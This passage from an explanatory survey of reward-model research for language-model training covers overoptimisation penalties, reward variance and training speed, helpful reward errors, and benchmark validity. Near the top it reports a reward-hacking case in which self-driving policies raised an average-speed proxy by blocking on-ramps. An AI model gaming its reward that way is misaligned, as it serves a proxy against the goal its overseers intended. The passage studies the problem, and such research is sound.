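| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than the reference. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and self-driving cars raised it by blocking the on-ramps so that motorway traffic could move freely.

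In the glucose task, a penalty on actions can fail because a policy that gives only slightly less insulin than the reference at each step can still let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the visited states accounts for this drift. For a language model that writes a single response, the two kinds of penalty are the same, and the difference between χ² and KL was small compared with the variation between runs.

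These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers could identify because they knew the true reward. The theoretically recommended strength depends on ρ, which is also hidden. But the χ² penalty on states and actions worked over a wider range of strengths, so a poor guess should do less damage.

### Accurate rewards that slow down learning

These guarantees all concern the final policy, but training may take a very long time to reach a good one. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that a reward model can rank every response correctly and still produce almost no progress in training.

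Suppose a language model writes one of two responses, each with probability 0.5. If their rewards are 0 and 1, policy gradient training lowers the first response's score and raises the second's, each at a rate of 0.25. This rate is the response's probability (0.5) times its reward's distance from the average (0.5). If the rewards are 0.50 and 0.51, the ranking is the same but the scores change 100 times more slowly. Rescaling the rewards can't always fix this, because responses that the model almost never writes may take up the rest of the reward's range.

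Razin and colleagues measure how well a reward model separates responses by the variance of its reward over the policy's own responses. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller raises this minimum tenfold. Training can be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model, and it can be fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly if that model scores one good response highly enough.

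To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several reward models and used another reward model as the true reward. They created one of the rewards by squeezing the true rewards together without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy but low variance. Training with it led to much slower progress than training with less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, and the artificial one influences them strongly.

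For about the first two passes, training on a learned reward worked better than training on the true one, which had less than half the learned reward's variance. With longer training, progress under the learned reward levelled off sooner than under the true one and could reverse. A reward model that suits one language model may also separate another's responses poorly, so no single reward model was best for all the language models trained. For best-of-N sampling, by contrast, variance doesn't matter and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

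### Harmless and helpful errors

Some reward errors may be worth having if speed matters. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on policy gradient training.

| Error in the learned reward | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: training may end at the bad response |
| A common bad response gets a middling score | Harmful: training may stall there |
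| A wrong score is below the policy's average | Harmless, unless the response is the best one |
| The response is extremely rare at the start | Harmless for a limited time |
| A common mediocre response gets a low score | Helpful: training doesn't stall there |

The helpful kind arises because training favours responses that are already common. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and 69 bad ones each have a reward of −1 and a probability of 1%. The average reward is −0.44. The push on each response is its probability times its reward minus the average, which is 0.01 × (1 + 0.44) ≈ 0.014 for the best response and 0.3 × (0.8 + 0.44) = 0.372 for the mediocre one. The mediocre response gains probability so quickly that the best one initially loses it.

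If the learned reward wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, training pushes up only the best response. Shang and colleagues prove that the time this saves can be arbitrarily long if the best response starts out rare enough. Their proof covers a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients, and assumes that raising one response's score doesn't directly affect any other's.

A similar effect occurred in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, that had to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only fully correct answers could teach both. Partial credit worked well when the two constraints were about equally easy, and in some other cases it succeeded where all-or-nothing rewards failed.

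### Do benchmarks predict the trained policy?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark of ranked responses. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares such scores with the results of training. Among eight strong reward models that it classes as on-policy, benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy. Among reward models this strong, the benchmark doesn't help developers choose.

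Shang and colleagues tried to improve on standard accuracy by not counting a ranking error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than standard accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

*R-Align* (2026) reports results for reward models that explain their verdicts in words. The accuracy of the verdicts alone was only weakly related to the results of training, but on one benchmark, a score that also took account of the reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with those results. A reward model that picks the right response for a bad reason may misjudge the new kinds of responses that training produces.

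Having a judge reason before it decides doesn't guarantee a better policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before choosing the better of two stories with judges that answer at once. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on readers' votes stood in for the true reward. The reasoning judges agreed with this stand-in more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but the judges that answered at once trained policies with a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons.

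When the judges and policies each had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. An untrained reasoning judge had been much less accurate on the fixed stories, but its policy finished higher, at 542. The policy trained by the judge that answered immediately peaked at 961. Earlier versions of a reasoning judge could also train better policies than later, more accurate versions.

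The reasoning and non-reasoning judges were also trained differently, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The large judge answered without reasoning first, which may have favoured policies trained by non-reasoning judges. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.
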